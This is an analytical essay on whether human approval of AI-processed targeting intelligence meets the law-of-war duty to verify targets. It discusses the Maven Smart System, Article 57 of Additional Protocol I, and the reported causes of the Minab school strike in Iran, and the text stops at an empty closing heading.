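# Human approval and the duty to verify AI-processed intelligence

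## What does a person approve when AI has prepared the information?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather, filter, classify, summarise or rank information for a person who makes the decision. Courts, police forces and welfare offices use such systems, and armed forces use them to choose targets. The systems produce AI-processed intelligence, which is information about people, places or events that an AI system has selected, labelled, combined or written up before a person sees it. A judge, an official or a commander then approves or rejects the proposed decision.

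The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command (a large headquarters that runs operations in one region or one field, such as transport) uses it. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). On 11 March 2026, in the second week of the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told the press that humans always make the final decision to engage a target. He said that AI tools "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", as quoted in Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

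Cooper's assurance concerns the last step and does not address what the earlier steps did to the information. That gap matters when the information is wrong. On the first day of the war, US missiles struck a school in Minab, Iran, that military data still labelled as a target, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry who spoke to The New York Times (2026).

### One building on its way to a target list

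In this example, a fictional long shed with a walled yard stands on the edge of a port. An army repaired lorries there until eight years ago, when it sold the place to a furniture maker. The targeting procedure in the example comes from the US doctrine for joint targeting (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), and the steps that involve AI follow published accounts of Maven.

A satellite picture of the shed gives the date and position and shows the shape of the roof and three lorries in the yard. It doesn't show who owns the shed or what happens inside. An analyst could look for further clues, but probably nobody opens the picture. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think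 tank.

Long before, an analyst entered the shed in a database of foreign installations as a military vehicle workshop, under an identification code. The entry lets people find the building and refer to it by the same name. It includes the analyst's reasons and doubts only if he typed them in, and nobody recorded the sale. Anyone who looks up the code now sees the category and perhaps its date.

A vision model then finds the lorries in the new picture and draws boxes around them. The system matches the position to the database entry and passes the shed on as a military site with vehicles present. The lorries are real, and the position does match the entry. Pictures in which the model found nothing of interest stay in storage, including one of a customer strapping a table to the roof of a car. The analyst can still open them, but nothing on the screen gives him a reason to.

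An officer asks a language model for an overview of military sites around the port and gets a ranked list that describes the shed as an "active" repair workshop. No analyst or sensor supplied the word "active". The model produced it by combining an old category with yesterday's photograph, and the present tense hides how much older the category is. If the list links to its sources, the officer can trace the description back to both.

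Staff now nominate the shed for target development, in which they identify and describe a proposed target and confirm that it is lawful. They open an electronic folder, fill in the minimum data that the doctrine requires and add the shed to a list of candidates. The commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet a candidate by checking what the place really is and does. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional and advise against requiring it for every candidate, because that would overload the agencies. They reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of being mischaracterised or of also having a civilian use. With its tidy record and fresh lorries, the shed does not appear to carry either risk. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, but it can include only places that somebody has already recognised as protected.

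A board compares the candidate target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a lawyer advises on the strike. The lawyer's conclusion may be sound on the facts in the folder, since an army's repair workshop is ordinarily a lawful target, but the lawyer relies on the folder for those facts and does not observe the yard directly.

The commander sees even less of the material. Staff condense each folder into a target brief, planners prepare a briefing on the whole plan, and the commander approves the list, rejects it or approves it with changes. The shed is one line among many on that list. The commander can ask for the brief, the folder and the photograph behind it, but even those might not expose the mistake, because the photograph does show lorries.

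Human staffs condensed and discarded material long before AI. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that his colleagues used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. That is a fair argument for having a machine gather the data, and staff could use the hours saved for checking. But they will do so only if somebody orders it, and people who gather material by hand at least see the items they leave out.

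### Inside the Maven Smart System

The Smart System is the main software platform of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an Army corps developed the system through exercises, classes it as an AI-based decision-support system. In those exercises, soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering them down to the lawful ones and setting priorities. The system supplied the images and algorithms and carried each request up the chain of command.

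Maven's most basic function is to bring data together. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, a figure CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The system puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that officials put the text alone at about 6 million pages a day.

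Computer-vision models trained to recognise particular kinds of object search satellite images and live drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference covered by Defense One that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images but now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked. The viewer's first sight of a place may therefore already include an interpretation of it. The boxes can be wrong. Soldiers in the exercises Probasco studied noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it.

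The language model handles text and the output of the other models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts work out courses of action. Palantir's documents also describe tools for analysing files that users upload. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role, but after a dispute over contract terms the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic went to court, and when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which model would replace Claude.

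The user sees this information on a map with a workflow attached. In the Defense Department's public demonstrations, a user selects a detection, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. The display varies with the user's role and security clearance, at least in the version Probasco describes, so two people handling the same target may see different information.

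Analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels, and commanders for approving the strikes. Department policy requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. CSIS calls the review of labels quick and straightforward and says the system can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour, but it gives no error rates to support that.

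Some of these statements are better supported than others. The doctrine is public, Cooper and Stanley spoke on the record, the department has shown the workflow on video, and Probasco's team watched a development exercise in June 2023. The evidence for the language-model tools is weaker. It consists of unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, Manson's interviews, and a 2023 Palantir demonstration that showed planned capabilities in a hypothetical scenario. Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, which breaks Maven down into modules, describes its own picture of the system's structure as "somewhat speculative".

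Reports conflict on Claude's part in the Iran war. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and Defense One likens it to a sophisticated interface. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a point of interest is where an analyst looks next. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) made the broader claim that Maven as a whole helped to identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons. Demonstrations and exercises also do not establish what an officer at Central Command had on the screen in February 2026.

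### Generating and filtering

A system generates information when it produces a label, summary or recommendation, and filters information when it determines which existing items reach the reader. Many tools do both. For example, US Transportation Command built a tool inside Maven that collects incoming State Department cables and summarises those likely to affect its work, such as cables about overflight rights. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports this, citing an interview in DefenseScoop.

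If the tool's summary gives the wrong date for an airspace closure, an officer who opens the cable can catch the error. If the tool leaves out the cable altogether, the officer gets an accurate summary of everything else, and reading it carefully won't reveal the omission. He would have to go to the cables themselves or hear of the closure from somebody else.

The shed example contains both a false statement, "active repair workshop," and an omission, the picture of the customer with the table. Either could have occurred without the other, and a reviewer who can test the statement may still have no way to notice the omission. Omissions can also occur without an AI filter. In the Minab case, an analyst noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's account of Los Angeles Times reporting. Ranking falls somewhere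 between a false statement and an omission, because a reviewer can still reach the item in nine-hundredth place by scrolling.

### Approval, verification and validation

Human approval is a person's authorisation of a proposed decision, regardless of what checking, if any, came before it. The commander who signs the list with the shed on it has approved the strike, even if he read only the list.

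Verification means checking whether the facts behind a particular decision are true now. An officer verifies the shed by ordering a new photograph, looking for signs of current military use and finding out who occupies the building. US practice includes a similar check. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, The New York Times reported.

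Validation means testing whether a data source or an AI system is reliable enough for a stated use. Testers validate the vision model by running it on a thousand pictures whose contents they already know, including some taken in fog and snow, and counting what it misses. The Joint Chiefs instead use the word for the board's review of a candidate target against the commander's guidance and the law, so a target can be "validated" in an American document even if nobody has tested the data behind it.

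Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others. A vision model that passes every test will still report lorries in a furniture maker's yard, because the lorries are real. An officer can establish the truth about one shed with an untested system, but learn little about how the system will do on the next shed.

### "Human in the loop"

Officials often answer worries about military AI by promising a "human in the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review of AI written for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In later usage, a human in the loop must give the command before a weapon acts, a human on the loop supervises the weapon and can override it, and a human off the loop plays no part.

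DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that whether a person is in the loop depends on what the loop includes. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on it if the loop is keeping the distance. In the case of the shed, the commander is in the loop if it is the order to strike, but there may be nobody in it if it is the sorting that left one photograph in storage.

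He also points out that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human does. It covers both an operator who understands the inputs and can change the outcome and one who presses a button whenever a red light comes on. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three law professors whose work he draws on, list nine roles that a human may fill in such a system. These include correcting errors, bearing liability, slowing the process down, lending it legitimacy and keeping a job in human hands. A person can fill several of these roles without checking any facts.

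Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, partly because people tend to over-rely on automated systems. But she does not conclude that humans should intervene more. Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely, and US policy accordingly asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than constant control. The launch example suits a narrow manoeuvre that a flight computer can handle from known settings. But whether an army still uses a particular shed depends on facts outside the system, which someone has to check.

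*Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a Pentagon manual on target development that treats diligence as part of preparing a target, well before anyone approves it. The law of war goes further and requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Does a person's approval of AI-processed intelligence satisfy this duty to verify, and if not, what would?

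## What does the law of war require an attacker to verify?

The duty to verify appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol took effect on 7 December 1978, and 169 states had accepted it by April 2010, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), the official text volume from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC prepared drafts of the treaty and later published a detailed commentary on it.

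### Article 57, clause by clause

The article opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats constant care as the principle behind the narrower rules that follow. The duty applies throughout planning and execution, not only when someone approves a strike.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the objectives are not civilians, civilian objects or under special protection, and that they are military objectives. They must also verify that no other rule in the Protocol prohibits the attack. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds the order of the text illogical because it puts civilian status first. The Protocol defines a civilian object as anything that is not a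 military objective, so an attacker can't determine that an object is civilian without first determining whether it is a military objective. Sari would have the attacker ask first whether the target is a military objective, and then whether some other rule still protects it.

A further clause requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, meaning the weapon and how it is used. A bad choice of either can undo careful checking. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, imagines an army that gathers good evidence that a factory is a lawful target. To protect its pilots, the army then orders them to bomb from so high that they can't tell the factory from similar civilian ones.

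Attackers must also refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian casualties. Judging whether casualties would be excessive depends on verification, as Sari notes, because the rule applies only to attacks aimed at a military objective. In the earlier example of the shed, staff who believe that an army repairs lorries there will look for civilians in the surrounding streets but won't count the furniture maker's carpenters, so their estimate of civilian harm will be wrong even if their arithmetic is correct.

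The obligations continue after the order to attack. If it becomes apparent that the attack is of a prohibited type, the attacker must cancel or suspend it. The ICRC's online casebook adds that attackers must warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit and, where they can choose between objectives, must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The ICRC's 1973 draft commentary gave a practical reason for treating the people who launch an attack separately from those who plan it: the planners' observations may have been partly wrong, or the situation may have changed. A pilot who flies over the shed and sees customers loading tables into their cars has to break off the attack. A cruise missile has no pilot to see them, so more depends on the checks before launch.

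### A military objective "in the circumstances ruling at the time"

Article 52(2) sets two conditions for calling an object a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". According to Just Security, that phrase requires an attacker to assess what the object is now.

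The shed met both conditions while the army repaired lorries in it. It stopped meeting them when the furniture maker took over, even though nobody told the people who kept the target database. The British military manual, which Sari cites, gives the similar example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere.

The definition also applies to individual objects, so belonging to a suitable category is not enough. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that doesn't establish whether the vehicle on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. In the *Strugar* case, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the Yugoslavia tribunal looked for credible intelligence that the particular target was military and found none. The mere possibility that enemy forces were somewhere inside the walls was no defence.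 In *Dragomir Milošević*, the tribunal's appeals judges likewise refused to judge attacks by the general character of the zone where the shells fell.

Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Article 50(1) contains a similar rule for persons. The presumption strongly protects a building that the attacker knows to be a school, but it protects the shed much less. The folder describes the shed as a military workshop, so an officer who trusts the folder has no doubt. The presumption can help only once somebody discovers, or at least suspects, the civilian use.

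### Who must verify, and how

The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only the higher levels of command could realistically fulfil it. In practice, states have applied it to lower levels too. The British manual covers anyone who has any discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief and their planning staffs to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The officers who put the shed on a list of candidates and planned the strike therefore share the duty with the commander who approves it.

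Article 57 doesn't specify what these people must do. Afghanistan complained at the conference that the text gave commanders in the field too little guidance. The ICRC had proposed flexible wording so that states could work out the details to suit their own forces.

Sari derives four steps from the rule. The attacker must gather information about the target and its surroundings, assess how reliable that information is, and decide whether the target meets the legal definition. The attacker must then confirm that the person or object about to come under fire is the one the staff examined, which Sari calls individuation. Only the legal decision is explicit in the rule's text, but it would mean little without the other steps.

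Some national and expert manuals give more detail on reliability. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. The Air and Missile Warfare Manual, an expert restatement of the law, calls for sources that are sufficiently up to date and reliable, and warns that the enemy may be planting false information. The folder on the shed contains two sources, the database entry and the new photograph. Only the entry gives information about who uses the building, and it is more than eight years old.

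Verification must also continue until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfill the duty to verify. Current intelligence must support the listing, which staff must keep reassessing.

Sari traces the four steps through NATO's targeting procedure and finds that no single stage completes them all. Staff assemble the target folder, and the intelligence in it goes through a quality check. A review board then decides whether the target is lawful, but it relies on the folder and may decide weeks before the strike. The commander's approval is a second legal check, in which the commander takes responsibility for the adequacy of the earlier work. Just before the attack, the forces carrying it out must positively identify the target, and Sari holds that the duty to verify is complete only then.

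Merel Ekelhof, a scholar whom Sari cites, observes that a formal positive identification may rest on a single source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. A crew could confirm the shed's position and the shape of its roof and still know nothing about its owner.

### What is feasible?

The ICRC's drafts gave negotiators a choice between saying that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military objectives and requiring them to take all reasonable steps to ensure it. Britain objected that the first version would create an unrealistic absolute obligation. Belgium drew the civil-law distinction between a duty to use the proper means and a duty to achieve a result, and favoured a duty of means. The conference settled on a duty to do "everything feasible".

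The duty therefore concerns the attacker's conduct rather than the result. An attacker who did everything feasible to verify the target has not breached it, even if the strike hit a civilian building. Checking nothing is a breach even if the building turns out to be a barracks.

States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) draws on paragraph 2198 of the ICRC commentary to explain that feasibility depends on the available information, the time for checking and the technical means. New Zealand's manual adds the risk to the force that would have to collect more information. The ICRC casebook includes the importance and urgency of destroying the target, and acknowledges that people often disagree about which precautions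 are feasible.

A state may decline a particular check because it would delay an operation, expose troops or tie up scarce aircraft. Wolf argues that the state must weigh these burdens against the number of civilians the check would probably save. It is unusual for military burdens to count in this way. As Wolf points out, a state can't bomb civilian objects on purpose and argue that the ban was too burdensome to follow.

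This makes the standard stricter for a well-equipped force with time to spare. A platoon under fire from a building may have no way to learn who owns it. An army with satellites that plans to strike a shed next week can order a new picture and ask who works there. If it does neither, it would need a good reason, such as a shortage of analysts during a large offensive, and even then it might have to explain why it could not postpone the strike. Kimberley Trapp, a legal scholar cited by Sari, goes further and argues that the Protocol requires states to develop the means of gathering information, in proportion to their resources.

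### A commander who relies on other people's intelligence

According to Völkerrechtsblog's explanation of paragraph 2195 of the ICRC commentary, a commander who attacks from a distance typically relies on intelligence services and reconnaissance, but remains responsible for assessing how reliable their information is.

The passage does not require a commander to repeat the analysts' work, and in a large campaign no commander could. A commander can ask how old the information is, how many sources support it and whether anybody has looked at the site recently. In the case of the shed, the first question would have exposed the problem, as long as somebody in the room knew the date of the database entry.

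The same paragraph of the commentary contains a more contested demand, that planners and commanders call for more information even if there is "only slight doubt". Many military lawyers reject this as unrealistic, since intelligence in war is rarely complete. Michael Schmitt and Eric Widmar, two of the critics Sari cites, observe that slight doubt will almost always exist where fighters hide among civilians. They have a point about how much doubt should stop an attack, but the commander still has to assess the information.

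States differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain's manual gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, while Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The Israeli Supreme Court, in a case about the targeted killing of civilians who take part in hostilities, called for information that the army had "most thoroughly verified". Sari prefers a threshold that varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

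Courts and manuals often handle these differences by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. In *Karadžić*, international appeals judges asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the information available then, could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action. This test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. The furniture maker's deeds, if found in an archive a year after the strike, would not by themselves prove that the commander was careless.

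But "available" information includes more than what the commander already had. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily decide on the basis of information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". A commander who could have got up-to-date information with one telephone call can't use the failure to call as an excuse. Arguments about a bad strike are therefore mostly about what the attacker could have found out, and how difficult that would have been.

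### The United States

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, but they can still owe similar duties under customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as law and binds even states outside a treaty. Just Security describes the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) as widely recognised custom and treats Article 57 as binding custom too.

It is less certain how closely customary law follows the treaty. In a roundtable talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker stressed that the views given were not necessarily those of the Israel Defense Forces. The speaker accepted that custom requires certain precautions in attack, but said that states disagree about the exact scope and phrasing of the customary rule compared with Article 57. A lawyer who wants to hold the United States to a particular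 word in the treaty may therefore have to show that the customary rule contains it.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, however, addresses many of the same points. The first feasible precaution it lists is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information used to assess a target. According to Sari, it also requires attackers to confirm that they are about to strike the intended person or object. The manual rules out attacks based on "mere speculation" and does not allow someone to be targeted solely for being a male of military age.

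An attack on a civilian object ordinarily violates the principle of distinction, because the target must in fact be a military objective. Under the US approach, as Just Security explains, an attacker meets that obligation by reasonably believing, in good faith, that the target is lawful. The belief must be reasonable because, if sincerity were enough, an officer who never opened the target folder would be legally safer than one who opened it and had doubts. On Just Security's reading, a sincere but negligent belief doesn't make a strike lawful afterwards, though it may reduce the blame. Failing to take reasonable steps to check the target would separately violate the duty to take precautions.

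US doctrine turns these rules into staff procedure. The Joint Chiefs' targeting publication requires target data to be current, according to Just Security. Staff must review intelligence from all sources during target development and may not simply accept a code already in a database. Officers, lawyers and the approving commander share responsibility for this, even when the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the code.

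Vetting by the intelligence agencies, in contrast, is optional, as the account of the shed showed. If a commander skips it, the duty to check the facts remains, and the staff who developed the target have to do the checking themselves. That may work well for a simple target with recent evidence, but it works poorly for an old record that looks complete.

Staff check targets even less when time is short. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that staff must work quickly on targets that appear during an operation and might not describe them in as much detail as other targets. The law allows for this because what is feasible depends partly on the time available. The same shortcuts are harder to justify for a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

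### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Just Security cites the case, which did not involve AI, as an example of the danger of using old target data that nobody systematically checks.

As Wolf explains, the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building, so another legal review of the building they meant to hit would not have helped. Somebody had to check what stood where the bombs would fall, a step Sari calls individuation. The shed has the opposite problem, because the army has found the right building but has old information about its use.

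Wolf uses the embassy to show that the duty must cover mistakes in identifying a target as well as mistakes in deciding that it is lawful. If the duty covered only the decision, an attacker could decide carefully and then undermine that decision by identifying the target carelessly, without breaking the law.

A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor took a similar view in its final report of June 2000. According to paragraph 29, a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. The commander must also direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. The duty therefore begins before anyone proposes a target, with keeping maps and records fit for use. A careful officer at the end of the process can make up for some defects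 in that system, but only with another source to consult.

Breaching this duty is not automatically a crime. Just Security explains that the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, and that even gross negligence is not enough. An attacker who honestly believed the embassy was another building would not meet that test. The United States has not joined this treaty either, although it accepts much of its substance as customary law.

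American military law sets a lower threshold. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, and a prosecutor need only prove that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The article applies only to uniformed service members, so a prosecutor could use it against an officer who accepted an old record without checking it, but not against a civilian analyst who failed to update it. If many people each handled a small part of the record, a prosecutor may also struggle to show who was responsible for the omission.

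## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

Two intelligence agencies and a regional command shared responsibility for the target record on the Minab school. The Pentagon's investigators have looked at the work of all three, but the Pentagon has not published their findings. Most public knowledge of the American side comes from unnamed officials who talked to The New York Times, CNN, Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. Satellite images are better evidence because outsiders can check them, but they show only what happened to the site, not who opened the record or what that person concluded.

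### From naval base to school

According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood in a town about 15 miles inland from the Strait of Hormuz. It shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school building had once belonged to the base.

Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues used satellite images to date the fence between the school and the base to some time from 2013 to 2016 (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, New York Times, 11 March). Amnesty International analysed satellite imagery and gave the same dates for a wall (reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Military Times, 2026). CNN found that images from 2016 showed the fence and a separate entrance for the school (cited in Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed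 Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026).

The New York Times reporters also saw that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that three public entrances had opened. The ground had been cleared, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the walls painted blue and pink. Officials could not tell the reporters exactly when the school opened. A Reuters investigation found that the school had a website and posted on social media, so the change was also visible online.

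Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the changes in the imagery subtle. A new wall may well be subtle without an older photograph for comparison. A painted sports field is harder to miss, and at least one analyst did notice that the place had changed.

### An old label in an old database

That analyst recorded the changes in 2019, in the tool with no link to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Decoder, citing the same report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. CNN's sources similarly said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Los Angeles Times and CNN may have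 talked to some of the same officials, so their agreement is not full confirmation.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It does the same job as the database of foreign installations in the shed example. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing information in, so an observation in another tool stays there until somebody copies it across. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The problems began long before Minab. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system.

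The DIA plans to replace MIDB with an automated system called MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, but the transition is years behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts' work. An earlier switch to MARS might not have saved the school, because the new system would have had to take in the note from the analyst's tool, and a person or a software rule would then have had to decide that the note overrode the existing category.

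The record also went out of date because of when the agencies review their targets. A former senior defence official explained in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialist analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, under several layers of oversight. They may not review it again until somebody considers striking it. This spares them from rechecking thousands of places that nobody will ever attack, but it leaves the updating to the weeks before a war, when they have the least time.

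The DIA had not made Iran's navy a priority either. According to Barnes and colleagues, it concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. After the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, CIA director George Tenet gave Congress a similar explanation, testifying that database upkeep had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". In that case, too, military planners assumed that the intelligence agency had verified the site.

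People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told Barnes and colleagues that the DIA gave Central Command "target coding" that still labelled the Minab school building as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The investigators did not yet understand how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA had anything newer.

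The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared, so the usual explanation of "old data" may be incomplete. Staff may have had a picture of a fenced-off school filed under a label from the time of the base. Newer pictures would have helped only if someone had compared them with the label.

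### A thousand targets in a few days

Former military leaders told Albergotti that the IRGC compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance. It would have come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list, military lawyers scrutinise it, and they would have removed a building they knew to be a school.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of what happened next, drawing on officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. According to The New Indian Express's summary of that account, the site's old classification entered the targeting process, and Maven helped combine the information and rank the targets. Klare makes a stronger claim, that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

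These accounts leave Maven's contribution uncertain. The Washington Post reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, while the officials who spoke to The New York Times attributed the school's coordinates to officers at Central Command. Officers can also create coordinates inside Maven. No public evidence shows that an AI model found the building or proposed it as a target, and no model was needed to find a compound already on a standing list.

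The administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, and diplomatic talks collapsed shortly beforehand, which left planners even less time to prepare, according to Bloomberg's sources. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Over five days, for example, that would be more than 200 targets a day.

In July, three sources told CNN that senior military officials had also been warned that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Reed quotes them. According to The New Arab, the alerts appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for target development, and analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists. A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn’t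 conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that the sources believe this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The published accounts don't establish whether any of these alerts concerned the school's own record or whether they were all general notices about old data in Iran. The difference matters because a commander who overrides a warning about one building has made a decision about that building. If most of the thousand entries carry the same warning, it does little to help staff choose which to check first.

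The proposed target then passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (the officers who develop targets), lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the military label remained high at every stage, according to Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. That is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of repeated warnings, unless the warnings reached the senior officers but not the reviewers, or the reviewers had grown used to them.

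Central Command's civilian-harm team did not review the site before the strike. The team, which assesses the danger to civilians and suggests precautions, had shrunk from ten people to one.

### The strike

The missiles struck on 28 February while the school was in session. A preschool teacher said that one explosion shattered her windows and a second quickly followed. When she led her five- and six-year-old pupils outside, the school was in flames. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, collected her account and those of parents and first responders. Its reporter Jeremy Scahill described her account in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

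President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, but not the school itself. Of the countries in the war, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks. Iran's state broadcaster also circulated photographs of missile fragments on a table in front of the ruined school. They looked like parts of a Tomahawk, but CNN could not confirm where they had fallen, according to its story on KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The physical evidence that a US missile hit the school is therefore partly indirect, and the case for US responsibility depends heavily on the preliminary inquiry's finding.

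According to most accounts that give a number, two missiles hit the school. Officials cited by Bloomberg counted two Tomahawks, according to Hindustan Times. Reuters (2026) reported that Iranian officials also described two strikes in quick succession, and witnesses cited by Drop Site described at least two direct hits. Military Times mentions only one missile. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had also hit 12 other structures in the IRGC compound.

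The death tolls vary more, partly because sources use the number 168 for different counts. Iranian officials told Reuters that 168 children were killed, and Iranian state media later added 14 adults. Barnes and colleagues quote an Iranian total of at least 175, which includes 168 schoolgirls according to Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. But Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives 168 as the minimum for all the dead. One version of Amnesty International's statement, *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* (2026), gives 168 as the total, while another gives 156 dead, more than 120 of them children.

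Drop Site also counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg's figure is more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. These lower counts are probably nearer the truth because they are similar and at least one of them rests on interviews in Minab, although the three organisations may have worked from overlapping lists of victims.

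### Human error, Maven or haste?

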